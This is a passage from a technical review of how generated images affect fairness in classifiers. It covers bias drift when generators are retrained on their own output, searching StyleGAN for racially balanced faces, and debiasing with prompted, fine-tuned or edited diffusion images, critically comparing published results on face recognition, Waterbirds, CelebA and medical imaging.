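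Retraining made colours more saturated with each generation, and Hu and colleagues suspected that this shifted the gender balance. If the model associated strong colours with women, more saturated images would also show more women. When they reduced the saturation after each round, the gender balance moved back towards its starting point for most occupations. The images' CLIP scores, which measure fit to the prompt, rose throughout the retraining because the model dropped details that the captions did not mention, so a developer who tracked only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

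### Adding generated images to the original data

Developers are more likely to add generated images to their original data than to discard the originals. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) simulated this practice.

1. Train a generator on the current dataset.
2. Generate new images and remove poor ones, using human judgement or scores from CLIP and the previous classifier.
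3. Add the remaining images to the original data, keeping generated images from at most three generations.
4. Train classifiers on the enlarged dataset, then train a new generator on it and repeat.

They measured bias partly by maximum disparity, the largest difference in accuracy between any two subgroups, and by similar measures averaged over pairs of subgroups. They also tracked accuracy on the worst-performing subgroups, and this measure gave different results.

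The first dataset, Colorized MNIST, contains handwritten digits in three colours. Over ten generations, most classifiers became more accurate, and gaps between pairs of subgroups stayed stable or narrowed slightly. When the colours were evenly spread over the digits at the start, accuracy on the subgroups improved for two large networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, and declined for three smaller ones. When the colours were uneven, VGG-19 became less accurate on the subgroups and AlexNet, a small network, became more accurate. Starting with biased data therefore did not lead to runaway bias, but the effect on subgroups depended on the classifier.

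CIFAR-20/100 contains small photographs in 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses that serve as subgroups. The generated images were poor, with FID above 200 in every generation. For classifiers trained from scratch, maximum disparity improved in all models, even though accuracy often fell, by up to 20% for the smallest network. Classifiers first trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, deteriorated faster, and more of them became less fair. Zhang and colleagues summarize the results on this dataset as a general decline in fairness, but that does not fit their detailed results for classifiers trained from scratch.

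In Hard ImageNet, the background often gives away the object, so a classifier can label an image correctly without using the object itself. Zhang and colleagues hid the object and measured how far accuracy fell. A large fall means that the classifier had been using the object. Over four generations of a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model, all the classifiers came to rely less on the spurious correlation between background and object. The larger classifiers tended to become less accurate, while the smaller ones improved at first.

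To explain these differences, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that each generation multiplies a classifier's bias by a factor. Hidden biases in the dataset, poor generated images and a generator that favours common cases raise this factor, while greater classifier capacity lowers it. Bias grows if the factor is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. Their own results fit the conjecture only partly. VGG-19 is a large network, yet its subgroup results worsened on the unevenly coloured digits. The formula also implies that a model that starts unbiased stays unbiased, but real generators can introduce new biases, as the colour saturation in Hu and colleagues' experiment suggests.

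### Why the findings differ

The share of real data explains part of the disagreement. The most severe losses occurred in loops with no real images, while Zhang and colleagues kept the original data throughout. Wyllie and colleagues found that collapse was much slower when half of the training data were real. When half of the X-rays were real, 52.6% of the images from He and colleagues' generator showed male patients after four generations, almost the same as the original 53.2%.

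Without real data, women's share of the X-rays fell by about a tenth per generation. Assuming the same loss with half real data, the simple model would predict about 62% male patients, a larger shift than was observed. Real images may therefore do more than dilute errors, perhaps by keeping each new generator accurate enough to lose less of women's share. But the evidence is thin, since the balance of men and women varied between mixtures and was further from the original with 75% real data than with 50%.

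Filtering can help or harm, depending on what it selects. Zhang et al. removed images that CLIP and the previous classifier scored as uncertain, which could also discard unfamiliar but valid images of rare groups. He et al. tried to avoid this problem. The medical-text version of their filter kept generated samples that resembled real data but favoured unusual real samples. For X-rays with 25% real data, filtering improved image quality by 40%, to nearly the level of an unfiltered mixture with 50% real data.

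Wyllie and colleagues selected images to try to fill each training batch with equal numbers from every combination of group and label. This generally preserved the groups' shares better than training without selection. However, the FairFace generators made too few faces from the rarest groups to fill the quotas. Reusing the same few images can also expose those groups to more of the generators' errors.

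The choice of bias measure also matters, because a gap between groups can narrow when a model gets worse for everyone. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% for one group and from 60% to 55% for another, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 15. This may partly explain the results on CIFAR-20/100, where the gaps narrowed while accuracy fell.

Finally, the damage from a loop can go unnoticed if the test data also come from the loop. When Wyllie and colleagues trained each classifier on labels from the previous one, each agreed with those labels almost perfectly and appeared almost perfectly fair. But on the original coloured digits, accuracy had fallen by 10 to 15 points over 40 generations and bias had grown. Detecting this kind of drift requires a fixed test set of real images whose labels do not come from any model in the loop.

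## Debiasing classifiers with images found by search

The proposal to correct bias with images found by search depends on four assumptions. The first is that a face recognition model makes more mistakes on dark-skinned people because its training data contain too few images of them. The others are that searching a generator can supply more of these images, that the new images have the right labels, and that they are realistic enough for every group. If all four assumptions hold, training on the images should narrow the group gap, which is the difference in accuracy between two groups.

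### A test with coloured shapes

Chang and colleagues first tried the idea on their coloured shapes, where these conditions are easy to meet. Their generator was a variational autoencoder, which learns by compressing each image to a few numbers (six here) and rebuilding it. They trained it on the 98% pattern of red triangles and blue squares. Their search then collected images spread evenly over both colours and both shapes.

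They also trained classifiers to tell triangles from squares, using five datasets in which 80% to 98% of the images followed the colour pattern. Fine-tuning these classifiers on the images found by search raised their accuracy on a balanced test set by up to about 27%, with the largest gains when the original data were most biased.

This is good evidence that a biased generator can supply data that stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut. But the task was easier than face recognition. The generator had seen some blue triangles, and it could make more by combining a familiar colour with a familiar shape. Almost any clean triangle is also realistic enough to teach a classifier what a triangle is.

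### Face recognition with and without the search

For face recognition, Chang and colleagues pretrained models on the synthetic faces found by search, then trained them on real photographs from either CASIA-WebFace, which has few dark-skinned people, or the racially balanced BUPT. As controls, they trained some models without pretraining and pretrained others on random StyleGAN2 faces. They included the random faces because extra training on any faces might help.

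The team ran each combination ten times and tested the models on RFW, using its African and Caucasian groups as proxies for dark and light skin. The table shows the results for pretraining sets of 50,000 faces. The ratio is accuracy on dark-skinned faces divided by accuracy on light-skinned ones.

| Real data | Pretraining | Dark-skinned | Light-skinned | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
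| CASIA | None | 88.08% | 94.05% | 5.97 | 93.65% |
| CASIA | Random faces | 88.69% | 94.67% | 5.98 | 93.68% |
| CASIA | Searched faces | 88.94% | 94.62% | 5.68 | 93.99% |
| BUPT | None | 96.22% | 97.58% | 1.36 | 98.60% |
| BUPT | Random faces | 96.17% | 97.82% | 1.65 | 98.31% |
| BUPT | Searched faces | 96.32% | 97.80% | 1.48 | 98.49% |

With CASIA, pretraining on searched faces raised accuracy on dark-skinned people by 0.86 points. Pretraining on random faces raised it by 0.61 points, so about 70% of the gain came from synthetic pretraining itself. The remaining 0.25 points are about twice their standard error, so a small real effect of search is likely but not certain. With only 15,000 synthetic faces, the difference between searched and random faces was 0.08 points, which could easily be due to chance.

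The gap narrowed because of the search. Random faces helped both groups equally, while faces found by search reduced the gap from 5.97 to 5.68 points, or by about a twentieth.

With BUPT, even this benefit disappeared. Searched faces improved results slightly for both groups, but more for light-skinned people, so the ratio fell from 98.60% to 98.49%, a change small enough to be chance. Searched faces still gave a slightly better ratio than random ones.

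Other changes to the training had much larger effects. Replacing CASIA with BUPT, without any synthetic faces, raised accuracy on dark-skinned people by more than eight points, although BUPT is also a much larger dataset. Changing the loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimise, had a similar effect. Chang and colleagues used AdaFace, which gives more weight to difficult examples. With the older ArcFace loss, accuracy on dark-skinned people was 79.7% without pretraining and 82.8% with searched faces. This gain of 3.1 points is larger than the gain with AdaFace, but the comparison had no random-face control, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the search.

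The benefit may be small partly because it fades as models train on real photographs. Models pretrained on searched faces began this stage with higher accuracy on dark-skinned people than the other models had, but their lead then shrank. Mixing synthetic and real images throughout training might preserve more of the lead, but Ibrahim and colleagues' medical classifiers did worse when trained on a mixture than when trained on synthetic images first and real ones afterward.

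### Three recognition models and three real datasets

Jain and colleagues ran a broader test in *Zero-shot racially balanced dataset generation using an existing biased StyleGAN2*. They searched either the z or the w space of StyleGAN2 to make four synthetic datasets, each with 15,000 or 50,000 invented people per racial group. They pretrained models on each dataset with three losses (ArcFace, AdaFace and ElasticFace), then trained them on real photographs. The table gives the largest gap between racial groups in RFW, in percentage points, for models later trained on photographs from VGGFace2, which is not racially balanced.

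| Pretraining | ArcFace | AdaFace | ElasticFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.68 | 12.33 | 6.87 |
| 15,000 per group, z | 7.13 | 9.58 | 7.53 |
| 15,000 per group, w | 7.45 | 10.73 | 7.57 |
| 50,000 per group, z | 7.17 | 10.25 | 8.08 |
| 50,000 per group, w | 6.65 | 13.62 | 7.52 |

For ArcFace, the gap narrowed with all four datasets. For AdaFace, it narrowed with three and widened with the fourth, where accuracy on African faces fell from 70.18% to 68.40% even though the dataset had as many Black people as white people. For ElasticFace, the gap widened with all four, while accuracy rose for every racial group. The gaps given for ElasticFace are slightly too low because they compare white with African faces even where accuracy was lowest on Asian faces. With the first synthetic dataset, for example, the largest gap was 8.39 points.

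The gap widened in eight of the twelve combinations of loss and synthetic dataset when the real data was BUPT, and in eight of twelve when it was BUPT-GlobalFace, the version that follows world demographics. Across all 36 combinations, the gap widened in 21 and narrowed in 15. These results do not support Jain and colleagues' conclusion that their method both improves accuracy and reduces bias.

The experiment also cannot show how much the balance contributed, because no model was pretrained on random StyleGAN2 faces. The paper gives one figure per combination with no margin of error, so some of the smaller changes may be noise. The models without pretraining were also surprisingly weak, which left them more to gain from any extra training. The ArcFace model trained on VGGFace2 scored 81.95% on LFW, a standard test, whereas *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review of synthetic face datasets,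 lists 99.55% for a model trained on the same photographs.

### Why accuracy can rise without equality

Pretraining teaches a model skills that help with faces from every group, such as ignoring changes in lighting and expression. The accuracy gap between groups narrows only if the group with the lowest accuracy gains more than the others.

With the first synthetic dataset, ElasticFace's accuracy rose from 70.92% to 77.08% for African faces and from 77.78% to 84.62% for white ones, so the gap between them grew by about 0.7 points. The difference is clearer in the error rates, which fell by 31% for white faces and 21% for African ones. The model would work better for a Black user than before, but that user would be at a greater disadvantage compared with a white user.

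A classifier trained on equal numbers of generated Black and white faces may still learn white faces better, since StyleGAN2's Black faces may be less varied. The classifier then finishes its training on real photographs, and if most of those show white people, this last stage biases it towards them again.

### How much of the gap comes from missing data

The first step of the argument is partly right. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, switching the training data from CASIA to the balanced BUPT dataset reduced the gap from 5.97 points to 1.36 but did not eliminate it. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, AdaFace still had a gap of 4.23 points after training on BUPT alone.

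Training data that address a different weakness may not narrow the gap in errors between groups. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) trained models on low-resolution pictures and tested them on blurred versions of RFW. The models mistook two different people for the same person most often when the faces were African and least often when they were Caucasian. Training on low-resolution pictures did not consistently reduce this difference.

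Some researchers already have balanced data, so they change the training method instead of adding images. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, for example, starts from BUPT's 1.3 million photographs and modifies the training objective.

### Whether the images are good enough for every group

A search can find many more faces from rare groups, but it does not find every kind of face within those groups. Most of the faces that Jain and colleagues collected as "Middle Eastern" were male. Jain and colleagues suggest that the race classifier may have been biased or that StyleGAN2 may not generate Middle Eastern women. Either way, a dataset with equal numbers of faces for each race can still have too few women of one race.

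Face recognition also needs correct identity labels, and the clusters that Chang and colleagues used as identities can include different people who look alike. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) suggests that such errors are common in synthetic datasets. Human raters judged whether the least similar pictures of each supposed person in several datasets could all show the same person. The real photographs of CASIA were rated more consistent than every synthetic dataset except DigiFace, which Microsoft built from 3D scans of real faces. The paper concludes that inconsistent identities may explain why models trained on synthetic faces are less accurate than those trained on real ones.

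The same study found that training images can give good average accuracy but worse results for some groups. Its synthetic dataset, VFace10K, has as many images as CASIA, and models trained on the two had similar average accuracy on five standard tests (93.89% and 94.79% respectively). The study then measured the share of matching pairs each model recognised in eight race and gender groups, using Wu and Bowyer's test set, which controls for pose, brightness and image quality. The CASIA model recognised between 98.8% and 99.8% in every group. The VFace10K model recognised 94.9% for white women but 82.2% for Asian women.

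Scores near 100% leave little room for a gap between groups, which makes CASIA look fairer than it is. On the harder BFW test, the best and worst groups still differed by 5 points for CASIA and nearly 13 for VFace10K. Neither dataset is demographically balanced, so these results don't test balanced synthetic data, but they show that good average accuracy doesn't prove that the images are realistic for every group.

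### Retraining the generator on its own balanced output

Images found by search can also train a new generator, which then produces balanced images without a search. In *Fair GANs through model rebalancing for extremely imbalanced class distributions*, Jain, Memon and Togelius (2023) used their outward search to make a racially balanced set of 13.5 million images, then trained a new StyleGAN2 on it without using any of the original photographs.

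They also added a penalty to the usual training loss:

L = L_StyleGAN + Σ λ_d max(0, 1/n − q_d)

Here n is the number of groups, q_d is the share of newly generated images that a classifier assigns to group d, and λ_d is a weight that is larger for groups the generator rarely produces. With six groups, the target share is 16.7%. If the classifier assigns only 5% of the images to the Indian group, the shortfall of 11.7 percentage points adds to the loss, while groups above the target add nothing.

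The distance between the generator's racial shares and an even split, which is 0 when all groups are equally common, fell from 0.4525 for the original generator to 0.0947 for the new one. Nearly all of the improvement came from the balanced images, since training on them without the penalty gave 0.0992, while using the penalty with the original photographs gave 0.4503. One likely reason the penalty helped so little is that it counts whole images per group. A slight change to a face rarely changes the count, so the penalty provides little guidance for training.

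The new generator seems to have lost variety. Recall, an estimate of how much of the variety in real photographs a generator covers, fell from 0.43 to 0.10, and FID rose from 4.6 to 27.2. Jain and colleagues argue that FID is misleading here because the reference photographs, from FFHQ, are mostly of white people. When they compared real FFHQ photographs of different racial groups, they found FID values between 12 and 60, but only 1.76 for two sets of white faces. A balanced generator will therefore score badly against FFHQ even if its faces are good.

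The objection to the FID figure is fair, but variety also fell in a test with a balanced reference. Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes, after removing images until the rarest class was a tenth as large as the most common. The new generator produced the classes almost as evenly as one trained on the full, balanced set, and FID improved from 11.1 to 6.3. Recall still fell from 0.44 to 0.39, compared with 0.57 for the generator trained on the full set.

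A generator with even shares but low recall may be a poor source of training data. The paper tests the images themselves, not a recognition model trained on them. Jain and colleagues retrained the generator only once, partly to limit the risk of model collapse. A second round would start from the less varied images of the first.

### Balanced face datasets since 2025

Newer datasets, including SynthFaces, mostly achieve balance with generators that take the desired race, age or gender as an input, which removes the need to search for a vector that produces it. When Karpukhin and colleagues replaced their identity model with balanced prompts to Flux.2, a text-to-image model, the groups were fairly even but the faces looked much more alike. Their own model had a milder form of this problem, with near duplicates most common for combinations of attributes that were rare in its training data.

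VariFace, another dataset with demographically balanced identities, shows that balance need not reduce accuracy much. *Beyond Real Faces* compares 21 synthetic datasets at roughly the size of CASIA, and VariFace comes first, averaging 94.1% on the five standard tests against 94.7% for CASIA. With six million images, about twelve times as many as CASIA, VariFace reaches 95.7%. These averages are a poor measure of accuracy gaps between groups, because the tests, which include AgeDB, contain so few people from some groups.

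Karpukhin and colleagues did measure gaps between groups. They generated 500,000 faces with their pipeline, requesting equal numbers for each group, and trained a recognition model on them. For each racial group, they divided the share of matching pairs the model missed by the share it missed overall, so a ratio of 1 means parity. The ratio for the worst-off group averaged 1.10 over the five standard tests, compared with 1.53 for a model trained on faces from Vec2Face, an earlier generator.

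However, the SynthFaces model was also much less accurate, at 76.4% on average against 93.5%, and this kind of ratio makes weak models look fairer. If a model misses 90% of all matching pairs, no group's ratio can exceed 1/0.9, or 1.11, even if the model misses every pair from that group. If it misses only 5%, the ratio can go as high as 20. Some of the SynthFaces model's apparent fairness may therefore come from its low accuracy.

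The two models also differed in architecture and amount of training data. Karpukhin and colleagues say the Vec2Face dataset has about 300,000 images, but the accuracy figures they give for it match those that *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* lists for a version with 15 million. They offer two explanations for their own model's low accuracy: balance may lower scores on these tests, and the model was at an earlier stage of training. VariFace's results make the second explanation more plausible.

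A second experiment by the same team came closer to isolating the effect of balance. They fine-tuned LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to identify people's gender, race and age, using either SynthFaces or Vec2Face identities drawn in the same style. They measured how much its accuracy on one attribute, such as gender, varied between groups defined by another, such as race. The average difference between the best and worst groups was 13.8 points with SynthFaces and 26.3 with Vec2Face, and this time the SynthFaces model was also more accurate. But the test images were generated too, so the result may not hold for photographs.

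Combining synthetic and real data is probably safer than using either alone. *Beyond Real Faces* reports that a mixture of the two gave the best results in the first round of FRCSyn, a competition on bias and difficult conditions in face recognition. In the second round, some teams' synthetic data gave better results than real datasets.

Researchers can also use balanced synthetic faces to test models. For this purpose, Baltsou, Sarridis and colleagues (2025), in *Designing and Generating Diverse, Equitable Face Image Datasets for Face Verification Tasks*, created 27,780 images of 926 invented people who vary in race, gender, weight, scars, hair and other features. Two widely used recognition models, ArcFace and Facenet, performed unequally across races and genders on these images. Testing depends even more on realism than training does. If the generator changes a person's identity between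 images more often for one group, a fair recognition model will appear biased against that group.

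## Debiasing classifiers with text-to-image and edited images

Searching StyleGAN for under-represented faces did little to make face recognition fairer. Many other classifiers fail for a more specific reason, a spurious correlation in their training data. In CelebA, for example, most blond people are women, so a classifier trained to detect blond hair often fails on blond men. Developers can describe the missing images in words, so they can generate them with a text-to-image model instead of searching a latent space. They can prompt the model for each group, fine-tune it on the few real examples, or edit existing images to change only the protected attribute, which is the one the classifier should ignore, such as gender.

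Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, compared prompting with several kinds of fine-tuning on three datasets.

| Dataset | Label to predict | Attribute to ignore | Images in the rarest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | 56 |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 1,387 |
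| UTKFace | Gender | Child or adult | 103 |

### Prompting for each group

Prompting doesn't require training the generator. A developer lists every combination of label and attribute, uses a template to turn each into a prompt such as "photo of a waterbird on land", and generates the same number of images for each combination. CLIP or a person then removes images that do not match their prompt.

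The typical failure is that the generator does not follow part of the prompt. When Basu and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 for waterbirds on land, more than half of the examples they show contained water, despite instructions to leave it out. The generator had learned the same association its images were supposed to correct. A more specific prompt, such as "photo of a flamingo on pavement", can help, but writing one requires knowledge of the subject.

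Prompted images can also differ in style from the real dataset. Waterbirds pictures are cut-out birds pasted onto separate backgrounds, which gives many of them an unnatural look that Stable Diffusion does not reproduce. For the four CelebA groups, FID between prompted and real images ranged from 78 to 134. The best fine-tuned models lowered it to between 39 and 59.

### Fine-tuning on the few real examples

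Fine-tuning shows the generator what the dataset looks like. Basu and colleagues tried three versions, each with a separate model for every group:

- LoRA keeps the generator's original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones.
- DreamBooth ties a set of pictures to a made-up word, which then stands for them in prompts. They used 100 pictures per group.
- Clustered DreamBooth first sorts a group's pictures into clusters with similar CLIP vectors, then trains one DreamBooth model per cluster.

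They added clusters because DreamBooth normally learns a single subject, such as one particular dog, from three to five pictures, whereas a group like blond men contains many different people. They set the number of clusters to about a twentieth of the size of the rarest group, capped at 20, which gave three for Waterbirds, five for UTKFace and 20 for CelebA.

A fine-tuned model often produces too little variety. For girls in UTKFace, ordinary DreamBooth made faces from a narrow range of ages and backgrounds, while the clustered version produced a wider range of both.

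Fine-tuning also needs real examples, which may be scarce. Basu and colleagues therefore tested versions of the datasets in which 99.9% of the images followed the spurious correlation. They trained on images of the opposite group, for instance using a model trained on blond women to generate blond men. On UTKFace, they used a model trained on boys to generate girls, and some of the images were greyscale, looked unlike the dataset or still showed boys.

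To filter the images, they gave each one a score:

score = α cos(image, label prompt) + (1 − α) cos(image, group average)

All the vectors come from CLIP. The first term measures whether the image shows the right label, and the second whether it resembles the real images of its group. With α = 0.5, they kept the top 75% of 5,000 images per group. This raised the final accuracy on the worst-performing group by about three points on each dataset, compared with a random selection. The filter therefore helped despite CLIP's biases, although the second term could also remove unusual members of a group.

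### Editing one attribute

Editing starts from an existing image, so most of the content can stay the same. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020) used an early version based on GANs in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*. They generated pairs of faces that had the same label but differed in a protected attribute, and added them to the real training data.

The method treats each attribute as a direction in the latent space. Let a be the direction for the label, such as smiling, and g the direction for gender, both of length 1. If d is the signed distance of a vector z from the boundary between men and women, its partner is

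z′ = z − 2d [g − (g · a)a] / [1 − (g · a)²]

Subtracting (g · a)a removes the part of the gender direction that would also change the smile. Suppose a = (1, 0), g = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (1, 0.5), with the gender boundary passing through the origin. Then d = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, and the partner is z′ = (1, −2). The smile value (the first coordinate) is still 1, while the gender value has changed from 1 to 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.

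The formula keeps only the chosen label fixed. If moving along the gender direction also changes hair length or make-up, the classifier may learn those as new shortcuts. A GAN trained on the biased dataset also learns from few examples of the rare combinations it must produce.

### Contrast sets for vision-language models

Newer editing models follow written instructions and can work on ordinary photographs. In *Balancing the Picture* (2023), Smith, Farinha and colleagues used one such model, InstructPix2Pix, to change the gender of people in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They wanted to test models like CLIP more fairly.

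In COCO's training set, about 2.6 times as many images have captions about men as about women. Men are over-represented in sports scenes and women in kitchens, so the background provides some information about gender. A gender classifier scored 63.4% when the people in each photograph were blacked out and 71.9% when they were visible, on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

Smith and colleagues built their contrast set as follows.

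1. Choose photographs with one person whose gender is clear from the captions.
2. Cut out the rectangle around the person and give it to the editing model with instructions such as "Turn this person into a woman".
3. Put the edited rectangle back into the photograph.
4. Compare each edit with its nearest neighbours in CLIP's space. Keep it if enough of the neighbours are real photographs and enough show the intended gender.
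5. Keep one male and one female version of each photograph, and discard the photograph if either is missing.

Only 3,973 of 11,541 photographs passed the filter. CLIP recognised the intended gender in 95.5% of the final images, up from 83.9% before filtering. The filter also used CLIP, so that improvement is partly due to using the same model to select and evaluate the images.

They then searched the images with captions that did not mention gender, and measured how far the top results departed from the expected gender balance:

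skew = ln(actual share / expected share)

The score for each search is the higher of the skew values for men and women. If the expected share is 50% and 16 of the top 25 images show men, the skew for men is ln(0.64/0.5), or about 0.25.

Two results suggest that COCO's own imbalances affect such tests. On the original photographs, a simple word-matching program with no access to gender words scored 0.29, about the same as CLIP's 0.28. Five versions of CLIP scored between 0.22 and 0.24 on the contrast set, and between 0.22 and 0.28 on a gender-balanced selection of the original photographs.

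Smith and colleagues conclude that much of the bias reported for these models comes from backgrounds and other context. The evidence is weaker for CLIP itself, whose score fell only from 0.26 on the balanced photographs to 0.23 on the contrast set. Random selection from a balanced set scores about 0.14, because 25 images rarely split evenly. The part of CLIP's score above chance therefore fell by about a quarter.

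The contrast set tests models but does not debias them. Developers could train on similar pairs, but the edits can themselves introduce stereotypes. Smith and colleagues warn that asking for a more feminine person may add pink clothes, and asking for a more masculine person may add a beard. Their filter also favoured simple scenes.

### When "generated" becomes a shortcut

Image generators leave traces that a classifier can detect, even if people cannot see them. Smith and colleagues edited both versions of each photograph, so signs of editing do not reveal the person's gender. If developers generate only the missing images, the traces could reveal gender.

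*From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) uses an example about birds to explain the problem. Suppose a dataset has 100 real waterbirds, 95 of them on water, and 100 real landbirds, 95 of them on land. A developer adds 90 generated images of waterbirds on land and 90 of landbirds on water, so that each combination has 95 images.

| Background and source | Waterbirds | Landbirds |
|---|---|---|
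| Water, real | 95 | 5 |
| Water, generated | 0 | 90 |
| Land, real | 5 | 95 |
| Land, generated | 90 | 0 |

Each background now has 95 waterbirds and 95 landbirds, so the background alone no longer predicts the bird. But a classifier can still predict the bird that matches the background in real images and the other bird in generated ones. This rule is right for 370 of the 380 images, or 97.4%, compared with 95% for the original shortcut. In use, every picture is real, so a classifier that learned this rule would again label every bird on water as a waterbird.

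Qraitem and colleagues proved that adding generated images cannot completely remove this kind of link when the real data contain the original correlation. The new images change the totals, but 95% of the real birds on water are still waterbirds. The link matters only if the classifier can tell real images from generated ones.

To fix this, they train the classifier in two stages, first on a balanced set of generated images and then on the real images. Each stage uses only one kind of image, so the classifier cannot use signs of generation to predict the label. It can still learn the original bias in the second stage, so they also tried adding methods that give more weight to rare groups.

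They tested the idea with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the same number of generated images for each method. They measured worst-group accuracy on SpuCo Animals, a dataset of dogs and birds with misleading backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the combination of label and attribute where it does worst.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6% |
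| Generated images only | 51.2% |
| Real images plus an equal number of generated images per group | 48.9% |
| Real images plus generated images that even out the groups | 59.5% |
| Real images first, then generated | 59.6% |
| Generated images first, then real | 72.6% |

A further experiment separated the effect of balance from the effect of extra training. On CelebA-HQ, a higher-quality version of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without generated images. It rose to 69.6% when the generated images had the same bias as the real ones, and to 82.3% when they were balanced, so more than half of the gain came from balance. In Chang and colleagues' face recognition experiment, by contrast, most of the gain came from pretraining on synthetic faces of any kind.

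Basu and colleagues also found that training in two stages worked better than training in one. With Clustered DreamBooth images, mixing real and generated data gave a worst-group accuracy of 48.3% on CelebA, almost the same as the 47.8% from real data alone, while training in two stages gave 84.1%. The advantage was smaller on Waterbirds (88.1% against 79.1% for the better mixture) and almost disappeared on UTKFace (76.0% against 74.8%).

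### Comparison with reweighting and resampling

Developers can also reweight or resample the images they already have. Reweighting penalizes mistakes on rare groups more heavily, and resampling shows the classifier images from those groups more often. If resampling made the four groups in Waterbirds equally common while keeping the training set at 4,795 images, each of the 56 images in the rarest group would appear about 21 times.

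Group-DRO adjusts the weights during training. It minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ denotes the classifier's parameters and L_g is its average loss on group g. Another method, SELF, retrains only the classifier's last layer on selected examples.

Basu and colleagues compared these methods with generated images. Their own versions first trained a classifier on generated images and then retrained only its last layer on the real data, which made the original bias less likely to return. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, first for the original dataset and then for the 99.9% version.

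| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7 / 29.0 | 47.8 / 31.7 | 74.3 / 31.0 |
| Group-DRO | 91.4 / 23.5 | 88.9 / 27.2 | 81.6 / 30.5 |
| SELF | 93.0 / 25.5 | 83.9 / 45.6 | 65.9 / 0.6 |
| From Fake to Real | 69.5 / 57.3 | 68.9 / 22.8 | 67.4 / 55.0 |
| Prompting | 74.6 / 69.9 | 76.4 / 77.1 | 62.0 / 67.8 |
| LoRA | 86.5 / 61.5 | 82.3 / 73.5 | 68.6 / 64.5 |
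| DreamBooth | 89.3 / 82.4 | 82.1 / 78.8 | 57.9 / 66.9 |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1 / 84.2 | 84.1 / 81.8 | 76.0 / 60.5 |

On the three original datasets, which each had at least 56 real images in the rarest group, Group-DRO beat every method that used generated images. It averaged 87.3%, against 82.7% for Clustered DreamBooth, and reweighting the groups took less compute than generating images.

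The ranking reversed when very few rare examples remained. Group-DRO's average fell to 27.1%, while Clustered DreamBooth reached 75.5% and plain prompting 71.6%. In a dataset the size of Waterbirds, a 99.9% correlation leaves about five images that break the pattern, and a classifier can memorise them if resampling keeps repeating them. A generator can add new examples because it has learned about birds and backgrounds from other data.

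Some of the advantage may come from the training method. Basu and colleagues trained their classifiers with an additional loss that moves the vectors of images with the same label closer together. Without this loss, Clustered DreamBooth's result on the 99.9% version of UTKFace fell from 60.5% to 49.6%, but on Waterbirds the result changed by only about one point.

The two-stage method in *From Fake to Real* scored low, and on the most biased version of CelebA it did worse than ordinary training. Basu and colleagues attribute its weakness to retraining the whole classifier on biased real data, which brings the bias back unless the developer tunes the training carefully.

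Combining generated images with reweighting can help. Qraitem and colleagues found that pretraining on generated images raised the worst-group accuracy of both resampling and Group-DRO by an average of 13 points across three datasets and several levels of bias. But the combination is not always best. On the 99.9% version of CelebA, Clustered DreamBooth followed by Group-DRO reached 64.4%, while retraining the last layer reached 81.8%.

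### Evidence from medical images

Medical classifiers often have to work in hospitals and populations that their training data did not cover. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, tested whether generated images help here. They trained diffusion models on labelled medical images, and on unlabelled ones where available. They generated equal numbers of images for each value of an attribute such as sex, while keeping each disease as common as in the original data, and mixed the generated images with the real ones.

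The largest gains were for skin disease. In the most unbalanced experiment, the real training data had at most 100 images from the under-represented sex. Adding generated images increased the detection rate for three high-risk conditions, including melanoma, relative to the classifier without them. The increase was 27% on patients from the same US population and 64% on patients from Australia. In the Australian test, the gap between the sexes also became 7.5 times smaller. Oversampling the under-represented sex narrowed the gap only slightly.

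Ktena and colleagues trained the diffusion model partly on unlabelled images from Australia, so the generator had information about the new population that the baseline classifier lacked. Part of the gain in the Australian result may come from that information rather than from balancing the sexes.

Their chest X-ray experiment lacked this advantage, and the benefit was smaller but still clear. On a dataset that neither model had seen, average performance over five conditions improved by 5.2% and the gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6%. Generated images also reduced the racial gap on the original dataset by 31.7%. The new dataset had no race labels, so they could not check whether this reduction carried over to it.

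Randomly altering the colours of real training images, a much simpler technique, did almost as well when the task was to find cancer in images of lymph node tissue. Ktena and colleagues tested it because hospitals stain tissue differently. Combining generated images with colour changes improved accuracy at a new hospital by 48.5% over a classifier trained with neither, but by only 3.2% over one trained with colour changes alone.

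These classifiers improved even though they were trained on real and generated images together. Generating equal numbers of images for every group may have limited the new shortcut, because signs that an image was generated did not indicate a particular sex or hospital. Ktena and colleagues did not compare this mixed training with two-stage training, which worked better in Ibrahim and colleagues' medical experiments.

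A classifier that is fair at one hospital may not be fair at another. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that removing demographic shortcuts reduced fairness gaps on familiar data, but that this fairness did not transfer when the data changed. The paper did not study generated images, but its result is a reason to test each classifier on real patients from the place where doctors will use it. Ktena and colleagues also warn that generated images cannot replace collecting data from under-represented groups.

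### Why better-looking generators can be worse

Ktena and colleagues expect results to improve as generators do. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, found the opposite for general image classification. They used 13 open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 to generate 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, with only the class name as a prompt, and trained a classifier on each model's images. The table shows some of the results.

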